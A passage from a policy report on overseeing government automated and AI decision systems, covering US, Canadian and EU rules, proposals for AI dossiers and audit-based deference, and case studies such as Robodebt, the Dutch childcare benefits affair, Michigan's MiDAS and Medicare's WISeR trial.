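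Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy had one, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos that it had not classed as high-impact. Removing the high-impact label is an easier way to avoid the requirements, and it needs no renewal, unlike a waiver, which must be recertified every year. The department removed the label from two deployed uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot. That may have been right for a general office assistant. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses, and according to Bracken, the agency's inspector general later called for better classification and a board to govern AI.

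Problems continued after the deadline. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, reports that the IRS had not assessed the risks of some of its hundreds of AI uses. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that Homeland Security and its immigration-enforcement agency have not met even the administration's minimal standards. The guidance may also need more work. GAO compared the January 2026 guidance with ten privacy challenges that experts had identified, and concluded that without further direction from OMB, agencies' use of AI would be more likely to disclose sensitive data.

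Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers fixed-rule programs as well as AI. Before a federal department uses a system to make or support decisions about people, it must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The answers produce a score that puts the system in one of four levels. A person must make the final decision unless the system is in one of the lower two levels.

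The score also depends on the safeguards that the department reports. If these earn at least 80% of the available points, the impact score is cut by 15%. A system that scores 58% would otherwise be at level three, which starts just above 50%. The deduction lowers its score to about 49%, or level two, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. Some of the safeguard points are for having documented processes, such as one for testing data for bias.

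Canadian departments had published only a few dozen assessments by late 2025, when the government's first AI register listed more than 400 systems. Many of those systems don't make decisions about people and need no assessment, so the difference doesn't measure how many departments broke the rules.

The European Union's AI Act requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights and register its use before they first use it. High-risk systems include many that help decide who gets welfare benefits. Public bodies must also assign trained people to oversee the system, and they must keep its logs for at least six months. That is short for a legislature, since an audit may begin a year after the decisions it examines. Like the US memorandum, the Act does not cover programs that only apply rules people wrote.

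These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Systems that public bodies already use by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly. It is therefore too early to tell whether the Act's procedures work.

### Caputo's three proposals

Caputo wants requirements like these to have force in court. His theory centres on "scrutability", or how easily people who took no part in a decision can understand it and see who was responsible. He argues that judges and legislators who couldn't assess technical decisions checked the agency's procedures instead, and that the required steps piled up. He calls the resulting delay, expense and defensive paperwork a "scrutability tax". He thinks AI could lower it, because an agency can test one system and rely on the results in many cases.

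McCubbins and colleagues would count some of that delay as a benefit. If AI shortens a three-year rulemaking to three months, the agency may complete every required step but leave Congress little time to react. Faster rulemaking therefore makes it more important for notices to be clear, which the Arkansas notice was not.

Caputo's first proposal is a "Model and System Dossier" for every AI system that an agency relies on to make rules or decide cases, with more detail when the stakes are higher. The dossier would be part of the administrative record, so people could challenge a decision in court because of what the dossier left out. It has nine parts, and the last column of the table gives invented examples of how an agency could fill in each one without helping an overseer.

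| Part | What the agency records | An entry that says little |
|---|---|---|
| Role | What the system does and how far officials can depart from its output | "Advisory", with no figures on how often officials disagree |
| Data | What it learned from, what it processes and any known gaps | "Past case files" |
| Performance | Error rates, consistency, and results for different groups | One accuracy figure from the supplier |
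| Stress tests | Attempts to make it fail, and the weaknesses that remain | A list of tests it passed |
| Monitoring | How staff will notice a decline and what triggers a review | "Quarterly review", with no trigger |
| Explanations | What anyone can reconstruct about a decision, and the limits of that | A sample explanation written by the model |
| Changes | What changed, when and why | "Routine update" |
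| Responsibility | Who owns the system and who may change it | The name of a committee |
| Supplier | Audit rights, access to data and claims of secrecy | "Commercially confidential" |

Caputo's second proposal is to require further procedural steps whenever a model changes materially. To decide whether a change is material, he would look at whether it alters the results, the factors behind them, the effects on particular groups or the basic design of the system. If it does, the agency would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects, which is less work than full public comment. But if the change alters the standard that the agency applies, Caputo thinks the agency has in effect amended its rule and should follow the normal procedure for amending one. He argues that this is compatible with *Perez* because the requirement depends on what the change does, not on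 the fact that the model was updated.

A trigger based only on overall results would miss many changes to individual decisions. Suppose an agency decides 1,000,000 claims a year and refuses 30% of them. An update turns 40,000 approvals into refusals and 40,000 refusals into approvals. The refusal rate is still 30%, but 80,000 people get a different answer. Replaying the same claims through both versions would reveal the change.

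Small updates can also add up. If an agency must give notice only when an update changes the refusal rate by at least one percentage point, ten updates that each add 0.9 points would raise the rate from 30% to 39% without notice. The agency should therefore compare each new version with the last one it announced to the public, not with last month's.

This would hold software to a stricter standard than people. If a third of an agency's adjudicators retired and their replacements refused more claims, the agency would not have to notify anyone. The stricter standard is still reasonable, because an agency can measure an update's effects before using it, but can't do the same with new recruits.

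The third proposal, "deference to audit", would change how judges review decisions made with AI. If the agency had tested, documented and monitored the system, and an independent auditor had verified this, judges would presume that the technical side of the decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by showing a specific fault, such as bias that the agency's tests had missed, but not by arguing that AI in general is untrustworthy. Caputo would rely on agencies' own audit units, GAO, inspectors general and a central office that reviews the riskiest systems. This looks optimistic, since agencies have recently withheld records from GAO and the president has dismissed inspectors general.

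Caputo writes that his plan will fail unless the cost of auditing grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems. If it grows just as fast, he says, the dossier becomes one more layer of procedure. Replay tests are cheap, which supports his view, but checking the answers is often still expensive.

### Can an agency comply and miss the point?

Michael Power, an accounting professor, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing can become a ritual. Organisations that expect an audit arrange their work to make it easy to audit, and auditors often check an organisation's system of controls instead of the work itself. A hospital or university can then have excellent paperwork without treating patients or teaching students any better. Most AI audits so far have also examined controls.

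Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described in 2006 what happened when the English health service set targets for its managers. Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some ambulance services recorded suspiciously many times just under eight minutes and very few just over. Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and some patients waited outside in ambulances because the four hours had not yet begun. Reported waiting times improved a great deal, and Bevan and Hood did not conclude that targets were useless, but nobody could tell how much of the improvement was real.

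The same thing could happen with procedures for AI. A US agency can meet its deadline by removing the high-impact label from a system, and a Canadian department can qualify for a lower impact level by documenting its processes. Caputo's plan would make compliance more valuable, because a good dossier would help an agency in court. He recognises that judicial review already encourages agencies to build "review-proof paper trails". He would still let people challenge an audited system, but a claimant who can't test the system herself will struggle to find bias that its auditors missed.

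AI also makes paperwork weaker evidence of effort. A 40-page impact assessment used to show that somebody had spent weeks thinking about a system. A language model can now write one in minutes, with plausible answers to every question.

Bevan and Hood suggested making assessment less predictable so that managers could not prepare only for what would be measured. Software suits this approach because an auditor can run it on cases that neither the agency nor the supplier has seen, and change the cases each time. If courts deferred only to systems that had passed such a test, they would reward correct decisions, and an agency could not improve its result by writing more documentation.

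## Complaints, appeals, courts and the press

An auditor can run unseen cases through a system only after somebody has decided to audit it. Fire-alarm oversight, such as a constituent's complaint, a lawsuit or a newspaper story, doesn't depend on that decision, but it starts with somebody the agency has treated wrongly.

### From harm to alarm

Oversight through complaints, appeals, courts and the press works only if people harmed by an agency notice the harm, learn what caused it, complain, convince whoever reads the complaint, and reach someone with the power to act. Automation affects each of these steps, as well as how many people the agency harms.

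When an automated system repeats an error across cases, it can harm many people at once, but this also makes someone more likely to raise the alarm. EPIC's *Government Use of AI* cites an audit of a commercial fraud-detection tool that wrongly flagged 600,000 eligible benefit claimants.

Most people notice a refusal or a demand for money, but they are less likely to notice that a program has moved their claim to the back of a queue. An agency can also hide harm from claimants by accident if it replaces letters with messages in an online account they rarely open.

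A claimant has to find out that software was involved, and EPIC notes that agencies often use these systems without the public's knowledge. If she thinks one official made a mistake, she will ask only for her own case to be corrected. But if she knows that a program did the same calculation for thousands of others, she has a reason to call a lawyer or a journalist. Dutch courts have tried to help. *Netherlands* (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026) explains that public bodies there must disclose the data and assumptions behind an automated decision without being asked.

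Few people complain even when they know they can. In 2018 the US health department's inspector general found that private Medicare insurers had reversed 75% of the denials that patients and doctors appealed, but that only 1% of denials were appealed. A letter from the Office of Representative DelBene (2026) cites the 75% as a sign that denials were often unfounded. That figure may overstate the problem, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The 1% is more worrying, because it means that appeals corrected fewer than one denial in a hundred. People could appeal more often if language models wrote them a decent letter in a minute. But if the models make unfounded complaints just as easy to write, Lupia and McCubbins's theory predicts that officials will have more reason to ignore all complaints.

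People who complain about software can have trouble being believed. Since 1999, English courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produces evidence that it wasn't. More than 900 people who ran post offices were convicted in cases that relied on the Post Office's faulty accounting software, Horizon, and the Post Office told many of them that nobody else had reported a problem. However, an investigator who takes a complaint seriously can check it with a replay test.

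Finally, the complaint has to reach someone who can change the system. Most appeal bodies decide one case at a time. In the Netherlands, according to Verboeket and van den Brink, a person disputing a decision about her own case goes to an administrative court, but a challenge to the use of the system goes to a civil court. A ruling on a shared system can have a very large effect. The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation* warns that one ruling against an unreliable AI component could taint years of enforcement. That risk gives an agency a strong reason to settle individual cases before a judge rules on the system itself.

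### How many victims does an alarm need?

Let n be the number of people harmed and q the chance that any one of them completes all the remaining steps. The chance that at least one complaint gets through is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose half the victims notice the harm, a fifth of those learn the cause, and a tenth of those complain. Half the complaints convince the person who reads them, and a fifth of those reach someone with power. Then q, the chance that any one victim's harm leads to an alarm, is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001. The chance of at least one alarm is only 2% if 20 scattered people are harmed, but 99% if one program harms 5,000.

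This advantage disappears if people don't know that a system was involved. Suppose that only one in 500 of those who notice the harm learns the cause, instead of one in five. Then q falls to 0.00001, and 5,000 victims have only a 5% chance of raising an alarm. It would take about 460,000 victims to bring the chance back to 99%. Stating in the decision letter that a program did the calculation could therefore raise the chance of an alarm as much as a hundredfold increase in the number of victims would.

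The formula assumes that complaints succeed or fail independently, which they rarely do. One newspaper story can make thousands of readers recognise their own case. But an agency that has decided its critics are cheats will dismiss them all. If there is a 30% chance that the agency has decided this, the chance of a successful alarm can't exceed 70%, however many people complain. The formula also counts a complaint as a success once it reaches someone with power, although that person may do nothing.

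### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed rule based on simple arithmetic. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. Suppose a student earned nothing for 13 fortnights while claiming benefits, then earned $26,000 in a job during the other 13. Averaging gives $1,000 for every fortnight, so the student seems to have hidden $13,000 of earnings while on benefits.

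The government knew about this flaw before the scheme began. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the royal commission's findings on Robodebt, describes a 2014 government comparison in which just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts calculated by hand. That year, a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. Officials then removed the references to averaging from the proposal that went to ministers, and the version that reached a cabinet committee said the way income was assessed would not change.

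Staff began applying the method on a large scale in July 2015, and an online system took over much of the work a year later. By Christmas 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the law journal LSJ. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) records heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept the scheme going until November 2019. With so many victims noticing and complaining, almost all of the delay came from how the government handled the complaints.

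Ministers and officials responded aggressively to criticism. The royal commission found that Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. The department said that about 80% of its initial letters had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% the error rate. Neither figure measured whether the debts were correct, because income averaging had produced many of them.

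The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent office that investigates complaints, began looking into the scheme in January 2017. Officials from the Department of Social Services met the ombudsman's staff that month and did not mention the 2014 legal advice. The royal commission concluded that the two departments had acted to deceive the ombudsman and so thwarted one of the best chances to end the scheme. In its report that April, the ombudsman criticised how the department treated people but did not decide whether averaging was lawful.

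People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had more success. The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017) reports that the tribunal set aside 960 welfare debt decisions out of 2,699 appeals lodged in the year to March 2017. Not all of these were Robodebt cases, but in March 2017 tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that the department could not base a debt on averaging alone.

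The department accepted such rulings for the person who had appealed and kept averaging everyone else's income. It could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, but that would have made the cases public, while first-tier rulings stayed unpublished, according to The Canberra Times. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the royal commission that she had never read the key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily (2023). She said that a branch of 400 people could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year. That is about 33 per person, and the branch only needed to pick out the important ones.

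Courts publish their rulings, so a lawsuit was harder to keep from the public. In February 2019 a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, challenged her debt in the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, and the government cancelled the debt. Another Legal Aid client, Deanna Amato, sued a few months later. The department recalculated her debt at $1.48, but her case continued, and on 27 November 2019 the government agreed to orders declaring the debt unlawful.

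By then it had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. It had recovered more than $750 million of this from 381,000 people. The New Daily puts the 2020 settlement at $1.2 billion.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that agencies tell people when they automate decisions, explain the process in plain language and give people a clear way to seek review. It also recommended that the tribunal publish important first-tier rulings. The Australian Government accepted the report's recommendations, at least in principle, and agreed that the existing checks should have stopped the scheme long before the court did.

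The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined how four agencies used tribunal rulings and found that none had a public, agency-wide plan for learning from them. It also notes that in August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on another method the Department of Social Services used to recalculate debts. Two months later, the department announced that it would follow its own reading of the law instead.

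### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch affair involved an AI system, but the harshest part was a rule that people applied. Parents received an allowance towards childcare costs and had to pay a share themselves. If they had not paid their full share, or could not prove that they had, the tax authority often demanded the entire year's allowance back. A shortfall of a few hundred euros could leave a family owing tens of thousands. Officials also labelled many of these parents fraudsters and refused them ordinary repayment plans.

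From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a predictive model that was trained on past childcare benefit applications and gave new ones a risk score. Staff checked the applications with the highest scores but did not learn why those applications had scored high. For several years one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Parents couldn't complain about the model because they did not know it existed, and the Dutch privacy regulator did not publish its findings on the model until July 2020.

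The first alarm came from the cases of a group of parents whom the model had not selected. In 2014 investigators suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud, and the tax authority stopped its customers' allowances. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, took up their cases. Each parent had seen only one unexplained decision, but she saw dozens of similar ones and could tell that they were not isolated mistakes. In August 2017 the national ombudsman published a report on 232 of these families and recommended compensation. The government took more than two years to provide it.

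The parents also went to court and mostly lost. The Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, held for years that the law required full repayment, which gave officials a credible reason to dismiss complaints. It reversed its position in October 2019 and later concluded that it had kept to its strict reading for too long.

Journalists and members of parliament did more to advance the case. Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper *Trouw* and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL began publishing about it in 2018. Two members of parliament from different parties, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions although ministers' answers were often incomplete. Omtzigt did so even though his own party was in government. When parents finally received their files in December 2019, officials had blacked out page after page.

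A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The model probably affected which families officials examined, and it made that choice harder to challenge. But the first lawyer, the ombudsman and the courts were all dealing with a repayment rule that anyone could read, and changing it still took more than five years.

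### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a fixed-rule program that compared what claimants had reported with employers' records. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread earnings evenly over a period and treated the average as the person's actual weekly earnings. When the figures did not match, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If no satisfactory answer arrived within about ten days, it could find the claimant guilty of fraud without anyone at the agency looking at the case. The claimant then had to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.

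Many people missed the questionnaire because it went to an online account they had stopped using when they found work. Some first heard of the accusation when the state seized their tax refund, long after the 30-day appeal period had ended. The alarm failed at the second step for these people because they could not complain about a decision they had never seen.

Lawyers noticed the pattern because similar clients kept coming to them. In April 2015 a group of claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court, and the *Detroit Metro Times* published an investigation that summer. The agency had stopped making fraud findings without human involvement by September 2015, less than two years after MiDAS began. The state took longer to deal with the earlier findings. It finished reviewing them in August 2017, after Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, pressed it to.

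The review allows a rare comparison between a program working alone and one working with people. MiDAS decided about 40,200 of the cases by itself, and 85% of those findings were wrong. Staff played some part in another 22,600, and 44% of those were wrong. Together, that is about 44,000 false accusations. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how many errors the staff prevented. It does suggest that human involvement helped, but adding staff clearly didn't solve the problem.

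### Did automation cause the delay?

Britain's Windrush scandal is a useful comparison because caseworkers made the decisions. Its victims were mostly people who had come from the Caribbean as children and had the right to stay in Britain, but had never received papers to prove it. From 2012 the government tightened immigration checks by employers, landlords and public services. Home Office staff often demanded documents for every year a person had lived in the country, and treated those who could not produce them as illegal immigrants. Some lost their jobs or were refused medical treatment, and others were detained or deported.

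The Legal Action Group, a charity, described the problem in an October 2014 report. Caribbean diplomats raised it with the government in 2016, and *The Guardian* began publishing individual stories in November 2017. The prime minister apologised in April 2018, and the home secretary resigned later that month.

| Case | What made the decisions | People affected | Early public or legal alarm | Practice stopped or changed |
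|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | A fixed rule, which staff applied before the online system did | More than 400,000 | Late 2016 | November 2019 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Staff applying a strict rule, with a predictive model choosing some of the files | More than 40,000 parents | 2014 | October 2019 |
| MiDAS | A fixed-rule program, sometimes with staff | About 44,000 false accusations | April 2015 | September 2015 |
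| Windrush | Caseworkers | At least 83 people probably removed wrongly; thousands more lost work, housing or services | October 2014 | April 2018 |

Warnings about Windrush took three and a half years to get a result, slightly longer than warnings about Robodebt. MiDAS was the most fully automated of the four and stopped soonest after the lawsuit. In February 2017 the department made Robodebt less automated by putting a manual step back into the process before any averaging, but the scheme remained unlawful for almost three more years. Automation therefore doesn't look like the main cause of the delays. In Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, officials assumed that the people complaining were probably cheating or had no right to be in the country, and changing the policy would have embarrassed ministers who had promised to be tough.

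Automation made each month of delay more harmful. Robodebt sent 20,000 notices a week, or about 87,000 a month, which no office of caseworkers could have done by hand.

Four cases can't settle the matter, especially because all of them became famous. If automation mainly hides harm at the second and third steps, where people notice it and learn the cause, the worst cases may be missing from the table because they never came to light. The Dutch model is the closest example, since it ran for seven years before the public learned how it worked.

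### The right to contest a formula

People who find out about a formula may still be unable to challenge it. Idaho's health department used one to set yearly care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. It was a simple statistical model in a spreadsheet, built from past spending. When many people's budgets fell in 2011, the department refused to explain the calculation, saying the formula was a trade secret.

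Some of the recipients sued in January 2012, in a case that became *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The judge, B. Lynn Winmill, ordered the state to disclose the formula, and the case grew into a class action for everyone the formula affected. Experts then found that the state's records were so poor that it had thrown out about two-thirds of them before building the formula. In March 2016 Winmill ruled that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy the constitutional right to due process, which requires a fair procedure before the state takes away a benefit. The state settled in 2017 and agreed to develop a replacement.

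The ruling required Idaho to fix the formula for all 4,000 people at once, which goes further than the ruling in Arkansas. The Arkansas department's mistake was inadequate notice, so it could adopt the same formula again if it gave better notice.

But no recipient could have won this case with her own file. It would show that her budget was too low, and the state could reply that any formula has a few bad results. To show that the formula was generally unreliable, the lawyers needed everybody's data, statistical experts and four years. The right to contest a formula is little use to someone without that kind of help. It would be even harder to use against a language model whose supplier keeps it secret, because experts couldn't check the model the way they can recalculate a spreadsheet in an afternoon.

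### Medicare's WISeR trial

Warnings can come much faster when professionals raise them, as a current American trial shows. In the trial, called WISeR, private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain. It began on 1 January 2026 in six states and covers 13 services. Doctors who want to be sure of payment must ask for approval first, which traditional Medicare had rarely required. A human clinician must review every denial. The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves.

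Some senators objected before the WISeR trial started, and a Senate Finance Committee background paper (2026) dates their first letter to September 2025. In *Snapshot Report* (April 2026), Cantwell, a Democratic senator, published a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, where procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight. The report also describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman. WISeR denied him a spinal injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March after his doctor appealed. In June, Tahir (2026) reported in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients were calling the trial "horrendous".

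Edgerly's doctor knew which programme had refused the injection, had probably seen other refusals, and could write the appeal, so Edgerly did not have to work out what had gone wrong. Hospitals could then compare their waiting times through their trade association. This makes q much higher than it was for Michigan's unemployed. But hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses to pay, so legislators had reason to look for other evidence before believing them.

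Much of that evidence came from a lawsuit that the digital-rights group EFF filed in March to get the records. In September, EFF published about 1,000 pages, which showed that two companies had denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, had denied more requests than it approved. One request had gone 83 days without an answer, which was due within three. In October, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced another 800 pages in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*.

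These later records show that Medicare's managers had noticed problems within weeks. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes letters the agency sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. On 6 February it told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter. It later questioned Virtix's pattern of denials and threatened to withhold payments from the Ohio contractor, whose online portal was late. This ordinary supervision seems to have worked reasonably quickly, but the public and most of Congress could not see it until EFF won the documents.

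The records are stronger evidence of bad administration than of bad AI. Late letters and a broken portal would delay patients whether people or AI made the decisions. The Ohio company's software was so far from ready that the company planned to approve every request automatically at first. A high number of denials doesn't prove that the denials were wrong, because the trial targets treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste. EFF had asked for any tests of the AI's accuracy or bias, and says that important questions about these systems remain unanswered. Without such tests, or a rerun of denied cases, outsiders can't tell how many patients the AI itself harmed.

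Appeals put only weak pressure on contractors. A contractor loses its fee when a patient gets a denial overturned, and according to EFF a low quality score reduces its pay by 5% to 10%. If a denial earned $100 and patients got one wrong denial in ten overturned, wrong denials would earn $90 each on average, or $81 after the largest quality deduction.

Congress has considered objections to the WISeR trial but has so far let it continue. In May 2026 the GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* that Medicare should have sent Congress the notice that launched WISeR, because the notice substantially affected the rights of patients and doctors. Senator Ron Wyden then introduced a resolution to repeal the notice, which the Senate defeated on 16 July. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the vote followed party lines,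 and Hanson gives the result as 46 to 50.

Some Republicans were less supportive of the trial than that vote suggests. A month earlier, the Republican-led House appropriations committee had approved a spending bill that would have cut off WISeR's funding. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law without that provision. The law expires on 11 December 2026, so members will have another chance to stop the trial before Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

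## Agency staff as a check: reviewing cases, refusing orders and reporting abuse

An agency's own staff can act on a bad decision before it hurts someone, whereas courts, reporters and members of Congress usually hear about it afterward. In the WISeR trial, a clinician has to review each denial before it goes out. Officials anywhere in government who receive an unlawful order can refuse it or tell Congress. Case review mostly catches mistakes that an agency's leaders would want to fix, while refusing orders and telling Congress matter when the leaders are at fault.

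### How much a reviewer can check

Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases a day and the agency employs 50 people to review them. Each reviewer gets 200 cases, which leaves 2.4 minutes per case in an eight-hour day with no breaks. If reading a file properly takes half an hour, the agency would need 625 reviewers.

Such a quick review may barely reduce the number of errors. Suppose 500 of an agency's 10,000 daily decisions are wrong, and reviewers catch and correct a fifth of them, or 100. If they also mistakenly overturn 1% of the 9,500 correct decisions, they add 95 new errors, leaving 495 wrong decisions instead of 500. The head of the agency could still truthfully tell a committee that a person reviewed every decision.

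The same 50 people could do more good by reviewing fewer cases. At 12 minutes per case, they can review 2,000 a day. Suppose software picks out 2,000 cases that contain 300 of the 500 errors, and the reviewers, now less rushed, correct 80% of those, or 240. If they also overturn 1% of the 1,700 correct decisions, they add 17 errors, which leaves 277 errors in total.

The 80% figure is a guess. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error checks in the US food-benefit programme, also assumes this figure rather than measuring it. The other 8,000 cases also go out without anyone checking them, and 200 of them are wrong, so whoever programs the selection decides which mistakes a person can find. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) similarly concludes, from a small experiment with one model, that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however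 competent they are.

### Do reviewers catch a system's errors?

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some got a system designed to be fair and others got one that discriminated. The participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. A legislator who saw only that reviewers had rejected 45% of a system's recommendations would probably think they were reviewing cases thoroughly, even if they rejected fair recommendations as often as biased ones.

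Discrimination is a hard test for reviewers, because someone who sees one applicant at a time has little chance of noticing a pattern. They may do better with an error that shows up in a single file, such as a wrong date of birth. Changing the system did help. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025), a unit of the European Commission.

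Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, is a common explanation for poor review, but the evidence for it among officials is mixed. *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) compared how readily people in the Netherlands followed equivalent advice from an algorithm and a human expert. It found no extra trust in the algorithm among ordinary citizens or 1,345 civil servants. The citizens, but not the civil servants, followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group. The childcare benefits affair, which was recent at the time, may have made the civil servants wary. If people defer to any confident adviser, an agency would also get poor review of a senior colleague's draft decision.

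Explaining the system to reviewers may not be enough to make them reject its poor recommendations. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice.

When people overrule a system, they often make the result worse. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a laboratory study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people predicted more accurately with an algorithm's advice than without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. The review also finds that judges frequently override recommendations and that some outperform the algorithm. In one study of sentencing, a defendant's age, marital status, job and race all helped predict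 when the judge would depart from the advice. Overrides can therefore bring back the inconsistency that a shared system was meant to remove.

### A review that worked

The best evidence in favour of human judgement comes from a child-protection agency in Colorado. When somebody reports suspected abuse, a team of about five social workers decides whether to send an investigator. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) let the teams see a model's score, from 1 to 20, of each child's risk of ending up in foster care, for a random selection of families. The trial had a sample of 4,681. The teams didn't have to consult the score, but did so in at least 73% of decisions.

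Children in the group with the tool later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the agency investigated the same share of families as before. The teams shifted investigations towards children who were more likely to come to harm, but they did not simply investigate the highest scores. Their notes suggest that having the score freed them to think about what had recently changed in a family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They had to estimate this because letting the algorithm decide was neither legal nor practical.

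The social workers had advantages that many reviewers lack. They knew what the caller had just alleged, information the model did not have, and they understood what the score was based on. They discussed each case together, and the larger teams treated groups of children more equally. They did not have extra time, since teams like these decide in minutes. They also made the decisions themselves with the score as an aid, rather than approving decisions a system had already made. The trial is therefore only indirect evidence about the reviewer with 200 finished decisions in her queue.

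Reviewers also need to be free to disagree with the AI, and managers may not want them to. theHRDIRECTOR's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* describes a laboratory experiment in which managers set bonuses for people who could accept or reject an AI's recommendation. Managers paid less to those who had rejected it, even when the outcome was better. A reviewer who learns this will approve the AI's recommendation when she is unsure, because she will be penalized less for a mistake if the AI made it too.

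A reviewer also has to know the job. Indiana once replaced caseworkers' interviews for food and health benefits with online forms and a call centre, a change that did not involve AI. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025) recounts that the new staff were too inexperienced for complex cases, denials rose by 50%, and the remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes until many of them burned out. An agency that automates its easy cases also removes the work that future reviewers would have learned from. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) reports interviews with six German officials, who said that most colleagues outside the digital units had few digital skills and heavy workloads, and saw supervising imperfect software as one more burden. Oversight in their agencies mostly happened when a project needed approval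 and tended to stop once it was running. Six interviews are too few to represent the German government, but an AI agent that takes thousands of steps a day would be hard to supervise that way.

### Green's objection

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human review can do more harm than good because it makes flawed systems look acceptable. He examined 41 policies that called for human oversight and found that the policies relied on people to do things that research suggests they cannot do. An agency that could not defend letting a program refuse benefits by itself can defend the same program once a caseworker has the final say, and the caseworker gets the blame when something goes wrong.

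A public register can give the same impression. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a register entry for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers assess eligibility for benefits. According to the entry, Avola decides nothing automatically. The study calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers may take the tool's output as objective, or their managers may expect them to.

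Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the decision suits one and that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to reject the plan. The Colorado trial is the kind of proof he has in mind, but nobody could have measured the tool's benefit without letting it run. Read strictly, Green's rule would have prevented the trial, so legislators who adopt the rule should allow small experiments. They should also remember that no agency ever had to prove that its caseworkers decided well.

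Reviewers are fairly easy to test. Airport security services project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice them. Similarly, a benefits agency could plant 100 wrong decisions a month among its reviewers' files, and stop any they approve from taking effect. If reviewers caught 20, an oversight committee would know that they catch roughly a fifth of such errors. The share of recommendations that reviewers reject is much less informative, because a 1% rejection rate could mean that the system is excellent or that reviewers have stopped reading the files.

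### What officials can refuse and reveal

Staff also learn what their agency is doing by handling its files. In the summer of 2019, the White House budget office held back about $391 million in military aid that Congress had approved for Ukraine. Mark Sandy, a career budget official, questioned whether the hold was legal. At the end of July, a political appointee took over Sandy's authority to sign the funding documents, and the hold continued.

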